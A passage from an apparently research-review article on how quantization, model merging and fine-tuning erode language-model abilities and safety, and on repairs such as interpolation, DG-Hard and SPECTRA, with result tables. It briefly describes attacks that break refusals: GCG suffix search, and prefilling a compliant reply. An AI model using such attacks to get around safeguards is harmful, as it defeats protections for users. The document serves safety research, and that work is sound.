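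*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. As with exam answers, uncertain responses changed more often than confident ones, here 3 to 11 times as often. If refusal works the same way, quantization will mostly affect requests that the original model narrowly refused or answered, and the refusal rate could rise or fall.

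## Why do abilities disappear when fine-tuned models are merged?

Merging usually combines several specialists, models fine-tuned from the same parent for different tasks. Merging can cancel or weaken part of what each specialist learned, and without further training, nothing corrects weights that work badly together. If the specialists have moved far from their parent, the merged model can also collapse, scoring far below the parent.

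### How merging adds up task vectors

Let θ₀ be the parent's weights and τ₁ to τ_K the task vectors of K specialists. The basic merge, known as task arithmetic, is

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_K),

where the coefficient λ sets how much of the specialists' changes to add. With λ = 1/K, this is the plain average of the specialists' weights.

Suppose a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist were fine-tuned from the same parent model. The table shows how fine-tuning changed three of the parent's weights in each specialist, and how each merging method would change them.

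| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Coding specialist | −0.04 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Plain average | +0.005 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| TIES | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| DARE, one random draw | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.03 |

In the plain average, the opposing changes to weight 1 almost cancel. Weight 2 gets only half of the mathematics specialist's change, because the coding specialist didn't change that weight. The average keeps the full change to weight 3.

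TIES is designed to prevent such losses in three steps. It first trims each task vector to its largest changes. In this example, keeping the two largest of three changes removes the mathematics specialist's +0.03 at weight 3. It then elects a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes, so weight 1 gets a plus because 0.05 is larger than 0.04. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the elected sign. The mathematics specialist's changes to weights 1 and 2 are kept in full, but the coding specialist's change to weight 1 is dropped.

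DARE drops each change at random with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, the surviving changes double. In the draw shown, the mathematics specialist keeps only its change to weight 2, and the coding specialist keeps its changes to weights 1 and 3. Another draw could keep the mathematics specialist's change to weight 1 and drop the coding specialist's. Over many draws, the mean result equals the plain average, so DARE doesn't consistently favour either specialist where their changes conflict.

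Averaging works at all because the specialists share a parent. Networks trained separately from random weights can store the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard bound on the damage from averaging two models:

L(θ_avg) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (β/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L is the loss and β limits how sharply it can curve. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the loss that averaging could add. Specialists from one parent often stay close enough to share a basin, a region of weight space in which scores hardly change. The bound is only a ceiling, though, and it doesn't show where the basin ends.

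### Predicting a collapse from the weights

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 merges from four model families. On six general tests, fifteen merges scored no more than about a point below the parent, and the other seven scored 14 to 31 points below it.

They define interference at each weight as the variance of the specialists' changes, which is the mean of the squared changes minus the square of the mean change. In the example, it is about 0.0020 at weight 1, 0.0009 at weight 2 and zero at weight 3. They then divide interference into cancellation, where changes oppose each other, and dispersion, which is the rest. With two specialists, cancellation is the square of the smaller of two opposing changes, capped at the total interference. In the example, cancellation is 0.0016 at weight 1 and zero elsewhere, which is 55%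 of the interference across all three weights. (The example leaves out a step that first rescales the task vectors to equal length.) The interference at weight 2 is all dispersion because only one specialist changed that weight, and the change may hold knowledge that the other lacks.

To predict collapse, they calculate

score = c √(Ī/K),

where Ī is the average interference across the merged weights and c is an extra multiplier on the averaged update, normally 1/K. The formula treats disagreement between specialists as independent random noise, which averaging reduces by a factor of √K. A threshold of 0.0019 caught five of the seven collapses and raised no false alarms. Lee and colleagues also predicted 14 outcomes before testing the merged models and got 12 right.

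One of the two misses combined Qwen2.5-Coder with its instruction-tuned version. Their updates mostly agree, so interference was low, but the average score fell from the parent's 68.1% to 39.3%. Because the extra multiplier halves the update, the merged model lies roughly halfway between the parent and the coding model. A merge can therefore collapse even when the models' updates barely conflict.

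The size of the weight changes may be the better explanation. Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder's weights are very far from its parent's, and five of the seven collapses involved a Qwen2.5 coding model. In the comparisons by Lee and colleagues, the total size of the changes separated collapses from harmless merges about as well as interference did, while measures of sign disagreement tended to be higher in the harmless merges. They also found that merging the 7B mathematics and coding specialists lowered the average from 68.0% to 49.5%, but adding an instruction-tuned specialist to the same pair gave 68.6%. This fits the explanation because their procedure shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest, and the instruction-tuned specialist's was probably short.

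### A repair that mostly restores the parent

Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors and then, in each layer, sets a threshold of

σ √(2 ln n),

where σ² is the layer's average interference and n is its number of weights. For 100 million weights, the threshold is about six times σ. PRISM sets smaller changes to zero and reduces larger ones by the threshold, with a rule that keeps at least 0.1% of the changes in each weight matrix. If cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the interference, it leaves the plain average alone. It therefore did nothing for the two collapses that the score had missed.

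The table shows the 7B mathematics and coding merge. Update size is relative to the plain average.

| Model | Update size | Six general tests | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 68.0% | 62.8% |
| Plain average | 100% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| TIES | 80% | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Plain average, shrunk evenly | 2.2% | 68.1% | 62.2% |
| PRISM | 2.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% |

PRISM prevents the collapse mainly by discarding nearly all of the update. Shrinking the plain average to the same size works equally well on the general tests. PRISM scores higher on coding, but it solves only five more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the parent. On MATH-500 it scores 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist, so the merged model lacks much of the specialist's skill.

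### Interference as a bystander

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested directly whether interference inside a merged model causes its collapse. The method runs the same prompt through the parent, the parent plus each task vector separately, and the parent plus both. If h₀, h_A, h_B and h_AB are the activations of these four models at some layer, then

interference = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀.

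This term is zero when the effects of the two task vectors add up. Zhu removed the whole term from collapsed models, and none of them recovered. The result held for two ways of producing a collapse and for two model sizes. A related measure, based on the models' output probabilities, varied by less than 2% across merging methods that performed very differently. Two existing measures of deviation in the models' internal states ranked the methods correctly.

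Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the shift that each task vector causes by itself, which would explain how merging two coding models that agree could still cause a collapse. This is consistent with the finding that the distance a model's weights move is a poor predictor of forgetting in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower a loss on real text. A merge moves them directly to a point that training never reached. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder works well, even though a model roughly halfway between it and its parent does not.

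### Which specialists combine badly

A merged model can also lose a specialist's skill without falling below the parent. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) combined eight specialists at a time, each trained on one short language task. Losses depended strongly on the task, but the five merging methods showed no statistically significant difference. With plain averaging, the 7B Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% at judging whether film reviews were positive, but from 88.0% to 63.2% at spotting duplicate questions. All five methods scored 63.2% on the second task, which suggests that the merged models gave the same answer every time.

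Across 28 pairs of 3B specialists, four measures of conflict between task vectors had no significant correlation with the performance loss from merging. The distance between the specialists' hidden states on the same inputs did correlate significantly with the loss under every merging method except DARE. This is to be expected, because if two specialists' hidden states are Δ apart, the merged model's must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. That limits how closely a merge can imitate both specialists, although it doesn't determine how much accuracy will fall. Cao and colleagues also replaced the least compatible specialist in one group of eight, which reduced the worst relative loss from 70.8% to below 20%.

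### Specialists trained for too long

Training specialist models for longer can make them more accurate individually but worse when merged. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained specialists on seven language tasks using T5, an older language model. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but merges of the longer-trained specialists scored at least 2.4 points lower under every method except plain averaging. Stopping each specialist's training early raised the score for the TIES merging method from 72.2% to 77.0%.

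One explanation is that late in training, models mostly memorize unusual examples, through weight changes that don't combine well. In image classifiers, over half of the training examples that merging caused the model to forget were among the hardest 30%. But removing the hardest examples from training made the merged models less accurate.

Lee and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained one 1.5B specialist on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. Another billion at five times the learning rate improved both specialists in their own fields, but the merged model then scored 35.8%, compared with the parent's 56.1%. The higher rate matters because they estimated that, at the original rate, the score would cross the danger threshold only after about 7.5 billion tokens.

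Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, partly disagree. They merged five LoRA specialists made from Qwen 3.5 models and measured training time as a multiple of the time each specialist took to reach its lowest validation loss. For the 4B model, the mathematics score with plain averaging fell from 64.8% at a quarter of that time to 20.3% at five times. With TIES, the score rose from 60.3% to 66.7% at three times. In the T5 experiments with LoRA, long training had reduced TIES's performance more than any other method's.

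The two studies used different models and learning-rate schedules, and Kozodoi and colleagues used a higher LoRA rank, which Horoi and colleagues had found to reduce the harm. No experiment isolates the effect of any of these differences. Even the best TIES merge scored far below the mathematics specialist's 78.0% and not much above the parent's 61.6%.

### Training specialists not to interfere

In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) briefly train each specialist further before merging. They train it to match its own original predictions on inputs from its task and the parent model's predictions on inputs from the other tasks. This should preserve its skill while limiting its effect on everything else.

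The table shows five specialists made from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. AdaMerging chooses the merging coefficients to make the model's predictions more confident. The last row divides each of the merged model's scores by the relevant specialist's score, then averages the results.

| Test | Specialist | Task arithmetic | AdaMerging | AdaMerging with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 60.8 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 60.1 |
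| Code | 58.7 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics | 82.1 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Other languages | 46.5 | 45.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| Relative average | 100 | 97.1 | 85.6 | 102.9 |

Without the safety test, the relative average would fall from 102.9 to 100.9. The best result for Gemma 2 9B was 104.6, but one existing merging method reached 103.0 without the extra training. The extra training used the test questions without their answers, which may have helped, but in a similar experiment with image classifiers, inputs from outside the test set gave nearly the same gains.

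Here too, the merged model had forgotten some things despite a similar overall score. After the extra training, the merged Llama model scored 60.1% on instruction following, compared with the specialist's 60.8%. But it succeeded on only 78.7% of the items the specialist had got right, so it had forgotten about a fifth of them and gained nearly as many that the specialist had got wrong.

### Merging publicly released models

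People who merge public models rarely have models that each specialize in a separate task. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 12 public models derived from each. The study merged random groups of these derived models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the results for task arithmetic.

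| Derivatives merged | Share that beat the parent | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Most single derivatives did worse than their parent on these tests, but merging enough of them produced a small gain. Averaging may dilute the damage specific to each derivative while preserving changes that many of them share. TIES stayed closer to the parent's score, with average gains below 0.2 points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which are more elaborate methods, moved the weights much further and did worse as more derivatives were merged. With all 12 derivatives, Iso-C scored 5.36 points below the parent on average.

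Hitit and colleagues also report that merges of four or more derivatives usually beat the best single derivative in three of the four families. The supporting figures are inconsistent, since they show 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B derivatives scoring above the one listed as best. The comparison with the parent is more reliable, but the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and the table by Ramesh and colleagues shows that a merge can keep its mathematics score while losing much of its ability to follow instructions.

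### Safety in merged models

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported that merging one misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the merged model. Later work shows that this can happen, but also that some merged models are safer than the models they combine.

In the Llama merges by Ramesh and colleagues, plain task arithmetic raised the safety score from the safety specialist's 84.6 to 90.9, but instruction following fell from 60.8 to 48.8. The Gemma merges showed the same pattern. XSTest, the safety test, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious. All five specialists came from an instruction-tuned parent that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the other four probably reinforced the safety specialist.

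Kozodoi and colleagues found much lower refusal rates. The table shows their 4B merges, made from specialists at their lowest validation loss. Accuracy is averaged across mathematics, code, instruction following and other languages, where the specialists averaged 59.2%.

| Merging method | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 48.1% | 25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.2% | 42.0% |
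| TIES | 51.1% | 53.5% |
| DARE with TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Greedy soup | 56.3% | 23.0% |

Greedy soup kept the most accuracy but not the most refusal. It adds specialists one at a time and keeps only those that raise accuracy on a validation set, so the safety specialist's refusals did not count toward including it. Kozodoi and colleagues do not report how often the parent or the safety specialist refused, so we can't tell from these figures whether merging removed a larger share of safety than of skill.

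Merging a safety specialist with a reasoning specialist can weaken both safety and reasoning. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports such merges for Qwen2.5 7B. The reasoning specialist scored 87.2% on school mathematics, but the merged model scored 50.4% with linear merging and 0.5% with DARE. On a test of attacks where lower scores are safer, the safety specialist scored 1.18, compared with 2.31 for task arithmetic and 1.19 for *ReasonAny*'s own merging method. Merging can also restore safety, at least on some measures. In *BYOL* (2026), models adapted to Chichewa and Māori did worse than Gemma 3 on English tests of bias and toxicity, but about as well after merging.

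Refusal rates may also be the wrong thing to measure. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) argues that tests of merged models should use attacks that adapt to the model, as real attackers would.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, show that a merged model can keep refusing harmful requests but lose the ability to sort requests by level of harm. They merged two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. One refused 88.0% of adversarial requests, and the other sorted medical requests into four levels of harm with 77.0% accuracy. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of adversarial requests, but their sorting accuracy fell to between 0.6% and 12.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the merged models were probably refusing or replying in the wrong format instead of choosing a level.

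The refusal specialist's task vector was four to five times as large as the sorting specialist's in every layer, which may be why the merged models kept refusing but lost the ability to sort. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on a dataset as small as the sorting specialist's, its large weight changes became much rarer. One merging method, DARE with TIES, then shifted the balance slightly towards sorting, with 20.0% sorting accuracy and only 29.2% refusal. The other three methods still lost nearly all of the sorting ability, so update size explains at most part of the loss.

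## Can moving the weights back toward the parent restore what was lost?

A developer with one damaged derivative, instead of several specialists to merge, can undo part of its update by mixing it with its own parent. If a is the derivative's share, the mixture is

θ(a) = (1 − a) θ_parent + a θ_derivative,

so a = 1 gives the derivative and a = 0 gives the parent. This interpolation needs no training data and very little computation. It sometimes restores most of what fine-tuning removed, but it can also produce a model that is worse than both of its ingredients.

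### Why a partial step back can help

Suppose the parent has the lowest possible loss on the old tasks, the derivative has the lowest possible loss on the new task, and both losses are quadratic. Let F be the total forgetting, G the total gain from fine-tuning, and a the mixture's position on the line from the parent (a = 0) to the derivative (a = 1). The mixture's old-task loss is then F a² above its minimum, and its new-task loss is G (1 − a)² above its minimum. The mixture therefore keeps 1 − (1 − a)² of the gain and removes 1 − a² of the forgetting.

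| Derivative's share, a | New gain kept | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |

At a = 0.7, the model loses 9% of what it learned on the new task and recovers half of what it lost on the old one. This is because the new-task loss is flat near the fine-tuned weights, where the old-task loss is steepest.

The percentages depend on the shape of the losses but not on the sizes of F and G. If the two models lie in different basins, the loss rises somewhere between them, and a mixture can do badly on every task. If fine-tuning stopped well short of the new-task minimum, the new-task loss still slopes at the fine-tuned weights, so even the first step back toward the parent raises it. Benchmark scores also don't change smoothly with the loss. A model may get no mathematics problems right until its loss has fallen a long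 way, so removing half of the extra loss could restore nearly all of a skill or none of it.

### From image classifiers to Command A

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced this kind of interpolation as WiSE-FT for image models in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022). Preference training can make a language model lose some of its pretrained skills, a loss known as the alignment tax. Yong Lin and colleagues applied interpolation to this problem in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), averaging the weights of the models from before and after preference training. According to Harmon and colleagues, this gave the best trade-off of the methods that Lin's group tried.

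*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its commercial model with 111 billion parameters, describes training separate experts for code, safety, mathematics and other areas from a model that could handle long inputs. The experts got worse at long inputs because their training generally used short texts. Mixing an expert's weights with those of the model it started from recovered "a significant proportion" of the lost ability and kept the new one. After reinforcement learning, Cohere also mixed the coding expert with its parent.

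Cohere gives no figures for the recovery, so its report is good evidence that a large developer found interpolation useful, but not of how much it helps. Cohere also warns that later training generally harms long-input performance and that the loss is hard to reverse, which is one reason every expert started from a model that could already handle long inputs. Cohere tracked about 500 metrics and found that testing the merged candidates was the bottleneck.

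### Mixtures that do worse than both models

Harmon and colleagues merged three 7B derivatives with their parents and concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They used linear interpolation and SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table shows the merges of Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model. The first column of figures is accuracy on logic questions, corrected for lucky guesses. The second is the share of all questions that Qwen2.5-Coder answered correctly and the merged model did not, with the same correction.

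| Model | Logic | Forgotten, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 52.5% | – |
| Coding model | 51.9% | – |
| Linear, 20% parent | 43.7% | 6.1% |
| Linear, 80% parent | 31.0% | 9.3% |
| SLERP, 20% parent | 24.6% | 12.3% |
| SLERP, 80% parent | 33.3% | 13.9% |

(The heading of the original table names the parent as the reference for forgetting, but the reference scores in it are the coding model's.)

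Both original models get about 52% on logic, and every mixture does worse. The quadratic picture can't explain this, because under it a mixture never does worse than both original models. The loss must rise between the two models, which is consistent with the collapse that Lee and colleagues saw in a model roughly halfway between the same parent and a coding derivative.

The mixtures of OpenThinker3 with its parent failed more severely, repeating words and phrases and usually never reaching an answer. Only OpenThinker's mixtures partly succeeded. They scored slightly higher than OpenThinker itself on MMLU, and the one that was 80% parent also slightly beat the parent, but the mixtures still forgot a moderate number of individual questions.

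Harmon and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They merged only two models at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and the weights may have moved further apart than is usual in merging research. They tested neither explanation, and three derivatives are too few to show when mixing is safe. The result is a good reason to distrust interpolation for heavily trained models, but it has little bearing on a model fine-tuned briefly on a single task.

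### Keeping only the strongest parts of the update

Abro and Tahir (2026) studied that lighter kind of fine-tuning in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The largest drop came from training Qwen on medical questions, which cut its score on GSM8K (school mathematics) from 93.0% to 1.1%.

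Their repair method, DG-Hard, treats the update to each weight matrix as a few strong patterns that carry the new task, plus random noise left over from thousands of small training steps. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into such patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. In an n by n matrix of pure noise with standard deviation σ, singular values stay below about 2σ√n, so anything clearly larger is probably signal. The repair has four steps for each matrix:

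1. Subtract the parent's weights from the derivative's and compute the singular values of the difference.
2. Estimate the noise level from the median singular value.
3. Delete every pattern whose singular value is below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Add what remains of the update to the parent's weights.

Suppose the singular values are 9, 4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The median is 1.2 and the threshold is 3.4, so thresholding keeps the first two patterns at full strength and removes the other three. Interpolation at a = 0.7 would shrink all five by 30%.

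| | Interpolation | DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| New-task score kept | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Losses on other tests recovered | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Gains on other tests kept | 55.8% | 73.1% |
| Unaffected tests left undamaged | 90.2% | 85.4% |

Plain interpolation did well here, and DG-Hard's main advantage was that it kept more of the accidental gains. On the collapsed medical model, interpolation recovered 92.3% of the lost GSM8K score and DG-Hard recovered 87.6%, which puts the repaired models at about 86% and 82%. On a score that balances general ability against the new task, DG-Hard won for six of the seven Qwen derivatives, while interpolation won for four of the seven Llama derivatives and tied on two. The average recovery figures are somewhat noisy because 19 of the 30 losses were under 10 points, and a one-point error changes the recovery percentage a lot when the loss is only three or four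 points.

The noise explanation is less convincing than the results. If the deleted patterns were only noise, deleting them would not have removed anything useful. But DG-Hard lost about a quarter of the gains on other tests, so some of the weak patterns evidently contained something the model had learned.

Abro and Tahir designed the method around capability and used no safety data, but for three of the seven training tasks they also measured how often the models refused harmful requests from HarmBench.

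| Model and training task | Parent | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama, WinoGrande | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

In the four cases where fine-tuning reduced refusal, the repair recovered an average of 79% of the loss, close to the 81% for capability. It was less effective at making answers less harmful, reversing only about half of the rise in harm scores in the two Llama models where they had clearly risen.

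The repair also reversed increases in refusals. Training on WikiQA raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%. So DG-Hard makes models behave more like their parents, not necessarily more safely, and this is an improvement only if the parent behaved better.

### Correcting the activations instead

Some repairs leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged. In *HyperRepair*, Tang and colleagues run 150 general prompts through the parent and the derivative and record how far the activations have shifted at each layer. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) uses these shifts to generate a side network with about 0.13% as many parameters as the model. The side network computes a correction to the final activations, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of it to apply for each prompt. Ideally, the gate is close to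 1 for general questions and close to 0 for questions in the derivative's speciality.

The derivatives kept 99.5% of their specialist scores. This is partly due to the gate, since leaving the correction permanently on raised the general scores further but lowered the specialist ones. The repaired models' general scores averaged 93.4% of the parents', but the damaged models already stood at about 82%, so HyperRepair recovered only roughly 62% of the loss. On the three tests that require writing out mathematics or code, it recovered about 58% for Qwen and 40% for Llama.

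Some of this is new ability rather than recovery, since one repaired Qwen model scored 65.4% on a multiple-choice test where the parent scored 51.4%. None of the 15 general tests measures refusal.

### Repairs aimed at refusal

Retraining on a few refusals can restore a model's safeguards, but developers can also edit the weights directly. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, copy selected weights back from the parent. They use a small set of harmful prompts, such as 256, to find how activations differ between the parent and the fine-tuned model. They then use gradients to find which weights would reduce that difference if restored to the parent's values. After copying those weights, they put some of the fine-tuned values back to preserve performance on the new task.

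Yang and colleagues moved the weights of 125 fine-tuned models back toward the parent, which reduced harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered new-task performance by 2.93%. They had deliberately mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data for 100 of these models, so the average is less representative of models fine-tuned on ordinary data.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, look for an update that makes harmful text less likely while barely changing the loss on harmless text. The update is approximately

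Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

where ∇L_harm is the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest and H measures how sharply the loss on harmless text curves. Multiplying by the inverse of H keeps the steps small in directions where harmless text would suffer and allows larger ones where it wouldn't. The formula contains no parent weights, so this is not interpolation, although the aim is to bring back the parent's behaviour.

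Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Each cell lists the results for the parent, fine-tuned and restored models, in that order. A lower loss on the new task is better.

| Model | New-task loss | Harmful answers, % | GSM8K, % | TruthfulQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 25.5 → 3.0 | 75.2 → 72.4 → 76.5 | 45.5 → 39.0 → 43.6 |
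| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 | 0.0 → 24.7 → 1.5 | 76.4 → 60.2 → 75.1 | 56.3 → 44.5 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 21.4 → 0.0 | 20.1 → 19.6 → 22.1 | 37.2 → 32.3 → 36.8 |

The restored models kept about 86% to 92% of the improvement on the new task, and harmful answers almost disappeared, but the refusals were still weaker than the parent's. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant reply, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 47.4% of the time before fine-tuning, 78.4% after it and 63.0% after restoration. Restoration therefore recovered only about half of the loss under this attack, compared with over 90% on ordinary requests.

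Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning never erased the safety behaviour. Their evidence is that losses on individual harmful prompts barely changed in relative terms (a correlation of 0.992 for Llama 2 7B), while losses on other text did. But the fine-tuned Llama 2 model in the table went from no harmful answers to 21.4%, so the relative losses probably don't measure refusal.

SPECTRA, from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, writes the parent's refusal direction into the derivative. The method has three steps:

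1. Compute the parent's refusal direction, r.
2. Run harmful prompts through the derivative and find the few output directions that a chosen layer uses most on them. Call the projection onto these directions Π.
3. Replace the layer's weights W with W + α r rᵀ Π W, where α sets the strength.

If the layer's old output was h, its new output is h + α (rᵀΠh) r. The edit therefore pushes the model toward refusal in proportion to how much h resembles the layer's usual response to harmful prompts, and should have little effect on ordinary prompts.

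The table shows attack success rates for five public derivatives before and after the edit. GCG is an attack that uses the model's weights to search for text that stops the model from refusing.

| Derivative | Harmful requests in its own field | GCG | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 |
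| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 |

Scores in each model's own field changed by no more than about 3 points. Scores on five general tests fell by an average of 0.3 points. The Gemma finance model had the largest drops, including 5 points on one test. It also became worse at remembering instructions during a conversation, with its score falling from 29.4% to 13.0%, though some other derivatives improved on that test and others got worse.

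Chhabra and colleagues also looked at why the medical Llama model had become easier to attack. At the layer they edited, the signal along the refusal direction had weakened by about a quarter, almost entirely because of weaker input from earlier layers rather than changes in that layer's own weights. SPECTRA compensates for the damage at a later layer without repairing the earlier ones, so its success doesn't show where fine-tuning caused the damage.

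### Do capability and safety return together?

In two of these studies, capability and safety recovered together. DG-Hard recovered similar shares of both, and Abro and Tahir suggest that a single mechanism may be behind the two losses. More surprisingly, the update to Qwen2.5 in the curvature experiments restored 14.9 of the 16.2 points the model had lost on GSM8K, although it was not designed to improve math, while harmful answers fell from 24.7% to 1.5%. Perhaps training on Dolly had pushed the model into a style of answering that hurt both math and safety, and the update weakened that style.

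However, recovering two abilities together is weak evidence that they were lost for the same reason. Undoing much of an update tends to repair whatever the update damaged, even if one part of the update harmed mathematical ability and an unrelated part harmed refusal.

The medical Qwen model from *Spectral Unforgetting* lost its ability to do school mathematics during fine-tuning but still refused harmful requests. Its refusal rate on those requests rose from 95.0% to 99.5%. It refused only 4.4% of harmless prompts, so it had not simply started refusing everything. After the repair, most of the mathematical ability returned, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell to 91.5%, slightly below the parent's.

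SPECTRA changed refusal with almost no effect on general scores, but its main results don't include the original parent models, so the derivatives it tested may have had little general ability to recover. A better test would restore the patterns in an update one at a time and measure mathematics and refusal after each. If the same few patterns damaged both, that would be much stronger evidence of a common cause than two averages that happen to be close.

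## Do leaderboards hide capability loss in community models?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts millions of public models, ran the best-known ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, from 2023 to 2025. It tested every submitted model on the same few benchmarks in the same way, and reports testing over 11,000 models. Many were community models, which hobbyists and small companies had made by fine-tuning or merging official releases. A high rank brought attention, so developers had a reason to raise their benchmark scores even if their models lost abilities that the benchmarks did not cover.

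### Choosing a model by its listed scores

Picking the model with the highest score does no damage by itself. Whether the winner has lost other abilities depends on how changes on the listed tests go together with changes elsewhere. Let L be a derivative's change from its parent on the listed tests, and U its change on unlisted ones. If the relationship is roughly linear, derivatives with a given L have an average unlisted change of

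μ_U + r (σ_U/σ_L)(L − μ_L),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each change across all derivatives, and r is the correlation between the two changes.

Suppose derivatives lose an average of 5 points on unlisted tests, with a standard deviation of 5 points on those tests and 3 on the listed ones. The winner scores 8 points above the average derivative on the listed tests. If r is zero, the winner's expected loss on the unlisted tests is also 5 points. If r is −0.3, it is 9 points, and if r is +0.3, it is 1 point. The leaderboard would show the same score in all three cases.

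The value of r probably depends on the kind of training. Tang and colleagues tested mathematics models that had gained a lot on competition problems but become much worse at following instructions, so ranking by mathematics alone would favour models with that loss. Similarly, Kozodoi and colleagues selected one of their merges, a greedy soup, by accuracy alone, and it refused fewer harmful requests than any of their other merges.

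### Luck in the top score

Part of a winning score is usually luck. GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error at 70% accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,319), or about 1.3 points. Among 1,000 equally good models with independent errors, the highest score will be 3.2 standard errors too high on average, or about 4 points. The winner would probably score lower on new questions even though it had lost no capability.

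Models with a common ancestor tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it falls from 4 points to 2. Counting fewer models reduces the excess much less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an earlier study that cut 3,862 leaderboard models to 591 by removing redundant ones. If errors were independent, that would lower the expected excess only from about 4.6 points to 3.9.

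People also tried more models than they submitted. The leaderboard published each result permanently, which discouraged selective reporting, but the testing software was public, so a developer could test a hundred versions privately and submit only the best.

### Merges of merges

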